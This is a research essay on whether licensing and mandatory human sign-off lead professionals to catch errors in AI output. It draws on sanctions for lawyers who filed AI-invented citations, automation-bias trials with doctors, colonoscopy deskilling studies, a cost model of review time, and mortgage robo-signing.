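If boards protected clients well, places with stricter licensing should have better services. The OECD review found no strong evidence that they do. One study in it found that US Air Force recruits from states with tougher dental licensing had no better dental health. Another, of a home-improvement website, found that customers paid attention to a worker's reviews but not to his licence, and that stricter licensing did not make them more satisfied. However, customers may not notice a safety problem for years, according to the same study.

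Some studies find that licensing helps. Licensing midwives in the early 20th century reduced maternal deaths in the United States by 6 to 7%, and two studies found that stricter rules improved teaching and childcare. But the teaching study measured teaching quality by how selective the teachers' universities were, which is a poor guide to how well they teach. According to the OECD, positive findings tend to come from the few studies of licensing when it was first introduced. This would make sense if the first rules excluded untrained people and later ones only made trained people study for longer.

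The benefits may also be concentrated in a few difficult cases that are hard to see in averages. Nearly all of this research is about the requirements for getting a licence, so it provides little evidence on whether a doctor who fears losing hers will read blood tests more carefully.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers who file AI-invented citations provide the best natural test so far of whether punishment makes professionals check AI output before they sign it. A language model asked for precedents may produce a convincing case name, date and quotation for a decision that doesn't exist. Anyone with a legal database can show that the case is invented and that the signer skipped the inquiry Rule 11 requires, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look. Because the failure is so easy to prove, punishment ought to work here if it can work at all.

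Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) reports that the database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Most of the other American cases involved people representing themselves. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), listed 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by late October. Lawyers were responsible for 18% and people without a lawyer for 64%.

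The largest penalties have become much heavier. The first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, ended in June 2023 with a $5,000 penalty. The largest American total is now $110,204, in Oregon, which includes the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. That month a lawyer in Ontario had to pay the regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert called this a Canadian record in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). On 24 November Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had also neglected clients, so the invented cases alone might have led to a lighter penalty.

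The typical penalty is far smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations and wanted sanctions.

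The number of cases did not fall as penalties rose. By February 2025, a federal court in Indiana had concluded that lighter sanctions were not deterring lawyers (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). Over a year later, Charlotin described a day on which ten cases came from ten different courts (Michigan Public, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

The database's growth rate may have levelled off, however. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases in late December 2025, and Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May. The database grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October. Lawyers were probably using AI more over that time, so each AI-assisted filing may have become less likely to contain an invented case. Fear of punishment could explain that, but so could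 judges no longer writing about every incident. Better software could too, although *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

Courts can fine people who represent themselves or dismiss their cases, but these people have no licence to lose, so they offer a rough comparison with lawyers. If the threat to their licences were making lawyers more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should be shrinking. Langham (2026) counted 208 lawyers among 524 instances in 2025, or 40%. In the American part of Charlotin's database, which runs to October 2026, the share is 39%. The comparison is weak because nobody knows how fast each group took up AI, but it shows no sign that licences made a difference.

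One reason may be that punishment is too unlikely. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 361 cases is a tiny number, though nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed. Suppose that checking a brief takes a lawyer an hour she could bill at $300, and that one unchecked brief in 200 leads to a $3,000 penalty. Checking then costs her $300 and saves her $15 on average. The risk of suspension or losing clients makes checking more worthwhile, but a lawyer who believes the software is reliable won't make this calculation.

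Courts also punish dishonesty more readily than carelessness. In 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer who had noticed the invented cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Heavier penalties for lying are reasonable, but they mean that a lawyer who didn't check the cases and then apologises promptly can expect a light penalty.

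A recent Delaware case shows how courts may treat a lawyer who signs a brief without time to check it. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. If courts excuse local lawyers who receive briefs late, law firms have less reason to send them briefs in time to read them.

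Opposing lawyers and judges don't always catch invented citations. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay his opponents' fees, partly because they had not alerted the court to his fake citations, according to the ABA Journal. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial judge's order in a criminal case because the order contained invented citations, and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Deterrence is less likely to work in medicine, because no opponent checks a doctor's prescription renewals for errors.

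### Companies that practise without a licence

If an AI company has no licence to revoke, a board can still order it to stop, and the state can take it to court. These measures work well against small firms. Allensworth told Marketplace about a Tennessee start-up that made facial-recognition software to help schools and hospitals keep out known sex offenders. The state's board of alarm installers decided that the founder was installing alarm systems and so needed a licence. He said that the months it would have taken to get one effectively shut down his business.

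Larger AI companies are harder to pursue. Allensworth points out that if a customer asks ChatGPT for a contract, it isn't clear whether the customer or OpenAI has practised law without a licence. The FTC avoided this question by accusing DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of deceiving customers. Its grounds were that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a lawyer. The company settled for $193,000.

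California may test the question in court. On 16 November 2026 Rohit Chopra, who heads the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said the agency was considering court action against companies that break state rules. Its boards and departments enforce state law in health care, finance, real estate and other fields. Chopra said licensing requirements in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI, adding, "There is no AI exception." EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, names no company. A lawsuit by the state would be less likely than a letter from a board of practising doctors to look like an attempt to shut out a competitor.

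Since January 2026, California has also prohibited AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence. Assembly Bill 489 extends an older ban on unlicensed people calling themselves "M.D." to companies that develop or deploy AI, and it covers both their advertising and their products' output to users. Health licensing boards enforce the law. Before it passed, the law firm Nixon Peabody questioned whether the boards would have the capacity to do so, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare*.

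This law protects a title, much as certification does, but doesn't regulate the advice. A chatbot that says it isn't a doctor can still tell a patient to stop taking his tablets without breaking this law. A lawyer quoted by PYMNTS expected companies could still use phrases such as "doctor-level" if licensed professionals were formally involved in developing or delivering the product. A company might therefore meet the requirement by hiring a doctor, even if she reviews very little.

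## How well professionals catch AI errors before they sign

Lawsuits and licensing boards can motivate a professional to check AI output, but she also has to notice what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals AI output with known mistakes and counting how many they miss. Most of the participants have been doctors, so there is much less evidence on lawyers, accountants and engineers. Researchers mainly look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

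### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

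These figures don't show how the radiologists would have graded the same mammograms without any suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study from July 2026 that made that comparison. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers alone but 39% with the tool, and eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these images slightly less when they used the tool.

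False alarms did much less damage. On 14 normal mammograms where the tool marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. One possible reason is that the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers. A tool's misses seem to be more dangerous than its false warnings. A draft that renews the man's blood pressure tablets without mentioning his potassium is a miss.

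Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's history, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The estimates improved their accuracy when the AI's confidence was very high and reduced it when the AI's confidence was low.

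The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's estimates as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same faint shadow, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what either opinion provides alone.

The radiologists therefore trusted AI too much in one experiment and too little in the other. Advice to be more sceptical of it would have helped the first group and hurt the second. Both groups lacked a way to tell which of its suggestions to believe.

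### Reviewing what a language model has written

In the experiment closest to a sign-off, Biro and colleagues (2025, summarised in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

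Training doctors to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

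Doctors who received sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group also received good advice on three cases, so the loss on its three flawed cases may have been about twice as large. Although the suggestions were optional, about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

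Doctors with AI training benefit when the advice is good. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 doctors, those with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those without. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what the participants achieved without help.

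For lawyers, the nearest equivalent is a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 American law students do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a specialised legal tool, or without AI. Both systems made the students faster, but with o1-preview they handed in more invented material than they did without AI, though they were free to remove it. Auditors may instead distrust AI. Benjamin Commerford and colleagues found in 2022 that when evidence contradicted a client's estimate, auditors proposed smaller corrections if it came from their firm's AI system rather than a human specialist. Neither study planted AI errors for licensed professionals to find. The invented citations that reach the courts show that lawyers miss some of these errors, but not what share.

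### Why errors get past a willing reader

People tend to use the first answer they see as the starting point for their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Doctors signing off on an AI draft nearly always see it before forming their own judgement, because it is already in the file when they open it.

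Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the four experiments with wrong AI output described above, 22% to 50% of the outputs were wrong. Good software might make one serious mistake in several hundred drafts, so a doctor who approves drafts all day could miss a larger share of the mistakes than participants in those experiments did, unless the clinic plants errors to keep her alert.

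Language models also remove clues that reviewers normally rely on. When a trainee doesn't understand a case, her note is often vague or badly organised, so the supervising doctor knows to look more closely. A language model writes equally fluent prose whether it is right or wrong. Doctors also can't find an omission just by reading carefully, because they have to know what the note should have included.

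People check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A clinic's software can make checking easier or harder. A doctor will probably look at the latest blood test if it is on the same screen as the draft, but she may not if she has to log in to the laboratory's system.

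Having the AI explain its reasoning, as developers often propose, has not reliably helped professionals catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations containing errors made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

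Giving professionals information the AI has not seen is more promising. In the chest X-ray experiment, the patient's history improved the radiologists' accuracy and the AI's estimates did not. The AI had not seen the history, so the history could expose mistakes that another look at the X-ray could not. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a California bill that applies this idea to employers who use algorithms in hiring and firing. The bill would require the person reviewing a recommendation to gather her own evidence about the worker.

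Some failures are invisible in any single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses a model in clinical use that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Doctors using it had not detected the problem. Each of them saw one patient at a time, and an occasional wrong warning is unremarkable. To find a fault like this, someone has to compare thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes, and professionals can sign each case without anyone doing that.

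### Whether responsibility makes reviewers more careful

Experiments may exaggerate the problem, because participants in most of them have nothing to lose if they are wrong, whereas a licensed professional does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine tested experts on a realistic version of their own work and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

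There is some direct evidence that responsibility helps. In a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RSNA, the radiologists' society whose journal published the mammogram study, reports that Dratsch has also recommended making users feel accountable for their decisions. This supports the idea behind licensing, provided professionals believe someone will look at how they reached their decisions.

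Doctors also seem warier in practice than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilots used few AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes were practically indistinguishable from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot, so there was no sign that they had copied its assessments. But neither finding shows how many errors the doctors caught. The message pilots also tested early versions of these tools, and doctors may edit less as the drafts improve.

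Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair description of the individual studies. But in experiments with different kinds of AI, wrong advice has repeatedly made doctors less accurate, and a licence is unlikely to remove that effect.

### The colonoscopy study

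Reviewers may also get worse at the work itself once AI helps them with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Her skill is usually measured by her detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the live video help while they are switched on. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it.

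*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors perform without AI after it has been introduced at their workplace. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for detecting polyps in late 2021, and examinations were done with or without it depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found precancerous polyps (adenomas) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

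The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that the patients also differed in other ways, and notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

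Venet Osmani notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when examinations with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths, with or without AI. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The study's lead authors told GI & Hepatology News that the drop in detection points to a real change in behaviour, which is compatible with his explanation. It is also unclear how serious the missed growths were, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

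Later research has not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could easily be chance. These results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller fall remains possible. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 matched patients, also found no decline in unassisted detection.

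The Polish study therefore probably overstates the loss, at least for experienced doctors over a few months or years. These doctors learned to do the work without AI, and most still did part of it that way. A doctor who approves AI drafts for ten years and never writes one herself would get much less practice, and none of these studies followed anyone like that.

### Learning the job when AI does the junior work

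The next generation of professionals may never have learned to work without AI, because the tasks they would train on are the ones AI can most easily take over. Licensing usually relies on people becoming competent by doing the simpler parts of the job under supervision. Junior lawyers read contracts, junior auditors check invoices, and trainee doctors write notes that their seniors correct.

The Norwegian trial is early evidence of what people learn from working with AI. Its seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the system, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after they lost it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first. The doctors hadn't got worse, but they hadn't learned from the AI how to find more polyps without it. Some performed only a few examinations in the last phase, so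 the trial could have missed a small improvement.

A large experiment in Turkish schools had a more worrying result. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with a version similar to ordinary ChatGPT solved many more practice problems, but then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. School mathematics is very different from medicine, but trainees who accept a finished diagnosis also miss practice in working out the answer themselves. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* similarly reports that AI support can improve trainees' immediate diagnoses but may reduce how many possibilities they come up with themselves. However, many of the warnings in that field come from opinion pieces and surveys.

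If trainees learn less, their licences won't show it. Licensing rules generally require an examination and years of supervised experience, which a trainee can complete by approving drafts. She could then hold the same licence as someone who qualified in 2015 but have much less experience of finding a diagnosis or a contractual trap on her own. Inexperienced people are also the easiest to mislead, as the least experienced radiologists were in the mammogram experiment. Boards could require a certain amount of work without AI, but employers would have to pay for it. The problem will appear slowly, because most of today's signers trained before language models existed.

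### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

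Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings, to check whether the extra cancers were harmless or the radiologists had missed other, more dangerous ones. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so screening with AI was at least no worse. It also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

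This is much stronger evidence than the reading experiments because the study involved real patients and tracked their outcomes. It shows that automation bias need not outweigh the benefits of AI, even where errors are rare. But the arrangement differs from most sign-offs in a helpful way. The software replaced many of the second readings and flagged the images that most needed two radiologists, so a radiologist still read every image rather than approving a report written by the software.

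MASAI shows that AI with radiologists can match or beat radiologists alone. But a legislature deciding whether to require a human signature needs to know how much the radiologists added to the AI, and MASAI can't measure that because it has no group of women whose mammograms only the software read.

### When the human makes the result worse

Several studies have compared AI working alone with professionals using it, and the person often adds nothing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors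 without it. The researchers had written its instructions carefully, so part of its lead over the doctors who used it may be because they did not know how to prompt it.

Newer trials are more favourable to doctors who use AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* reports that both approaches beat conventional resources. However, the clinicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where the person was better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

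Mandatory sign-off can start to do harm as AI improves, even if reviewers remain just as skilled, and AI has improved a great deal since most of these experiments. Suppose software drafts 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 95% of them right. If the doctor catches 30% of the mistakes, roughly the rate for the doctors who reviewed messages, she fixes 15 of the 50 bad drafts. If she also spoils 2% of the good ones, she introduces 19 new mistakes. If the software gets 99% right, she fixes three drafts and spoils about 20.

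This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but preventing one fatal prescription renewal outweighs many needless changes to the number of tablets in a bottle. Written cases also favour the AI because they include all the relevant information. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that the patient is confused, or know that he never takes his tablets. Her review can add something when she has information the AI lacks, even if the AI reasons better.

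Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists learn to weigh AI advice correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimates, and few should go to a radiologist with AI. If the law requires a professional to approve every case, the AI can't work alone. If a clinic also has the AI write every draft, every case goes to a radiologist with AI, the combination that did worst in their analysis.

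Regulators have occasionally allowed AI to work alone. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, a system that checks for eye damage met the FDA's targets without a specialist reviewing its results. It correctly identified 87.2% of the people with eye damage and 90.7% of those without it. The system checks for only one condition, and later examinations can show whether it was right.

For broader work, these findings are an argument against asking a doctor to reread everything and change whatever she dislikes. They are a weaker argument against requiring her to check particular facts. If she has to open the latest blood test before she can approve the renewal, she is unlikely to spoil a good draft, and she will see the potassium result whether or not the software took it into account.

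## How cost pressure turns review into a formality

Opening the latest blood test before each renewal might take the doctor a minute, which the clinic has to pay for. That money is well spent if the software gets one draft in 20 wrong. But if it gets only one in several thousand wrong, she will find no errors on almost every day she works, and her employer will wonder whether the checks are worth paying for.

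### A model of review time

A simple model shows how this pressure works. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A signer spends t minutes on each draft, and her time costs w dollars a minute. The software gets a fraction e of its drafts wrong. If a draft contains an error, she catches it with probability 1 − exp(−kt), where k measures how fast she finds errors. Each extra minute catches the same share of the errors that remain, so the first minute is the most useful. Every error she misses costs L dollars. The average cost of a draft is then

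wt + eL × exp(−kt)

The first term is the cost of her time and the second is the expected cost of the errors she misses. The total is lowest when one more minute of review costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

t* = ln(keL/w)/k

This holds only if keL, the rate at which review saves money when she first looks at a draft, is greater than her pay, w. If it is lower, even a glance costs more than it saves, and the cheapest review time is zero.

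Suppose w is 3, or $180 an hour, and k is 0.5, which means she catches about 39% of the remaining errors each minute. The table shows the cheapest review time when a missed error costs $20,000 and when it costs $2,000.

| Software's error rate | Review time if L = $20,000 | Errors missed per 10,000 drafts | Review time if L = $2,000 | Errors missed per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2 minutes | 3 | 5.6 minutes | 30 |
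| 1% | 7.0 minutes | 3 | 2.4 minutes | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 minutes | 3 | None | 10 |
| 0.02% | None | 2 | None | 2 |

With L at $20,000, the rate of missed errors stays the same while the software becomes 50 times more accurate. As long as the clinic does any review, missed errors equal w/(kL), or 3 in 10,000, whatever the software's error rate. The clinic uses the whole improvement to shorten reviews. Patients become safer only after the error rate drops below 0.03%, when the clinic has stopped reviewing.

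Stopping can be the right decision if L equals all the harm an error does to anyone. At an error rate of 0.02%, 10,000 drafts contain two errors, which together do $40,000 of harm. Reviewing every draft for one minute would cost $30,000 and prevent less than $16,000 of that harm, so the doctor would do more good by seeing patients.

The clinic has too little incentive to review when L is smaller than the harm. Few injured patients make a claim, and insurance pays most of the claims that are made, so a clinic may bear only a small part of the cost of its errors. Suppose an error does $20,000 of harm but costs the clinic $2,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clinic stops reviewing. It saves about $7 per draft, while its patients suffer an average of $14 more harm per draft.

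A law that only requires a signature doesn't change this calculation. Signing takes a few seconds whether or not the doctor has read the draft, so if a clinic's costs are lowest when the doctor spends no time on review, it will pay only for the signature. Khan describes bills that exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, so even a cursory review can be enough to avoid disclosure.

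### What the model leaves out

In the model, the signer finds errors equally fast however rare they are, but people tend to miss more of what they seldom see. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as the software's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, and L is $20,000, the review time that minimizes total cost is about 2 minutes. Missed errors then double to 6 in 10,000, leaving patients worse off than they were with the less accurate software. The model also leaves out the good drafts that a reviewer spoils, which are a reason to review less.

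It also assumes that the clinic knows the error rate. A clinic that stops reviewing has no easy way to find out that a software update has raised the rate from 0.02% to 2%. Checking a random sample would reveal the increase in a fraction of the time it takes to check everything. The clinic could also divide its review time according to risk, spending none on a healthy patient on a low dose and ten minutes on a man whose kidneys are failing.

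Finally, the model treats the signer and her employer as one person. The doctor may lose her licence over a bad approval, while the clinic keeps the money it saves on her time. She may also care about her patients and read more than her financial interest justifies. It is hard to work out in theory whether these motives are strong enough to outweigh a production target, but several industries have put signers in this position.

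### Robo-signing

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender usually has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. An employee of the lender swears in an affidavit that she has personal knowledge of the debt. Judges often decided these cases on the documents alone, so a false affidavit could go unchallenged. When foreclosures surged after the housing crash, the companies that managed the loans had employees sign huge numbers of affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

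*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the US housing department's watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General, covers five large mortgage companies. Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at Ally Financial, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. Signing 400 in an eight-hour day would have left him at most 72 seconds for each. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reports that a Chase employee admitted in another case that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but said she knew that "my staff has personal knowledge". National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that one Bank of America manager signed about 8,800 documents a month and that the bank expected staff to process as many as 50 an hour.

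The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) gives the best account of the cost pressure. Some signers at Wells Fargo handled up to 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own name was spelled correctly. The bank had made several of them "vice president of loan documentation" so that they could sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Signers told senior managers that they couldn't cope with the workload, and in March 2008 the bank responded by cutting the time allowed for affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Documents arrived at 9 a.m. and were due back by noon, and an email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for them. Signers often had more than 100 documents, which would have left less than 18 seconds for each.

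One middle manager at Wells Fargo then had her staff read and verify every affidavit before signing it. She planned to do this for two weeks to show how many people the work needed. Within days the backlog was so large that her superiors noticed and told her to stop and go back to signing without reading.

The affidavits were also supposed to pass a second check by a notary, who has to watch the person sign, but at Wells Fargo that check became a formality too. Notaries there stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, usually without seeing anyone sign, and some stamped documents that nobody had signed yet.

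Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, exposed the practice. He was defending a homeowner for free when he noticed Stephan's name on several documents, ABA Journal reports. He questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. Stephan had given similar testimony in a Florida case six months earlier, but the foreclosures had continued. That autumn, three of the five companies announced that they were halting foreclosures or evictions in the affected states while they reviewed their procedures.

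In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement, most of it in relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts. The best-known prison sentence went to Lorraine Brown, head of DocX, which prepared mortgage documents for lenders. Her staff forged the signatures of authorised signers, and she hired cheaper temporary workers who could sign thousands of documents a day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*, DocX filed more than a million fraudulent documents, and Brown did this to increase profits. MortgageOrb's *Former LPS Exec Gets Five Years For Mortgage Fraud Scheme* calls hers one of the few criminal prosecutions of a top mortgage executive after the crisis. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and it is much easier to prove that a signature was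 forged than that a signer didn't read the document.

Both licensed and unlicensed people did this kind of work. Most robo-signers held no professional licence, so a defender of licensing could say that the banks gave the job to people with little to lose, but American debt collection firms used licensed lawyers.

### Lawyers who approved automated lawsuits

Daniel Bock owed about $8,000 on a credit card. A company called Midland bought the debt and hired a New Jersey law firm, Pressler and Pressler, to collect it. The federal judge in Bock's later case against the firm described its methods (McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*). Midland sent the firm its data electronically. Software and staff without law degrees checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt, whether his address was valid and whether the deadline for suing had passed. They then filled in a standard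 complaint and put it in a queue for the lawyer who approved the firm's lawsuits in New Jersey.

The lawyer had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If nothing looked wrong, he typed "GD", for "good", and the software added his signature. He approved 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and sometimes reviewed as many as 1,000. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673 and rejected ten. The firm's records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds. Nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's credit card agreement or the contract under which Midland had bought the debt.

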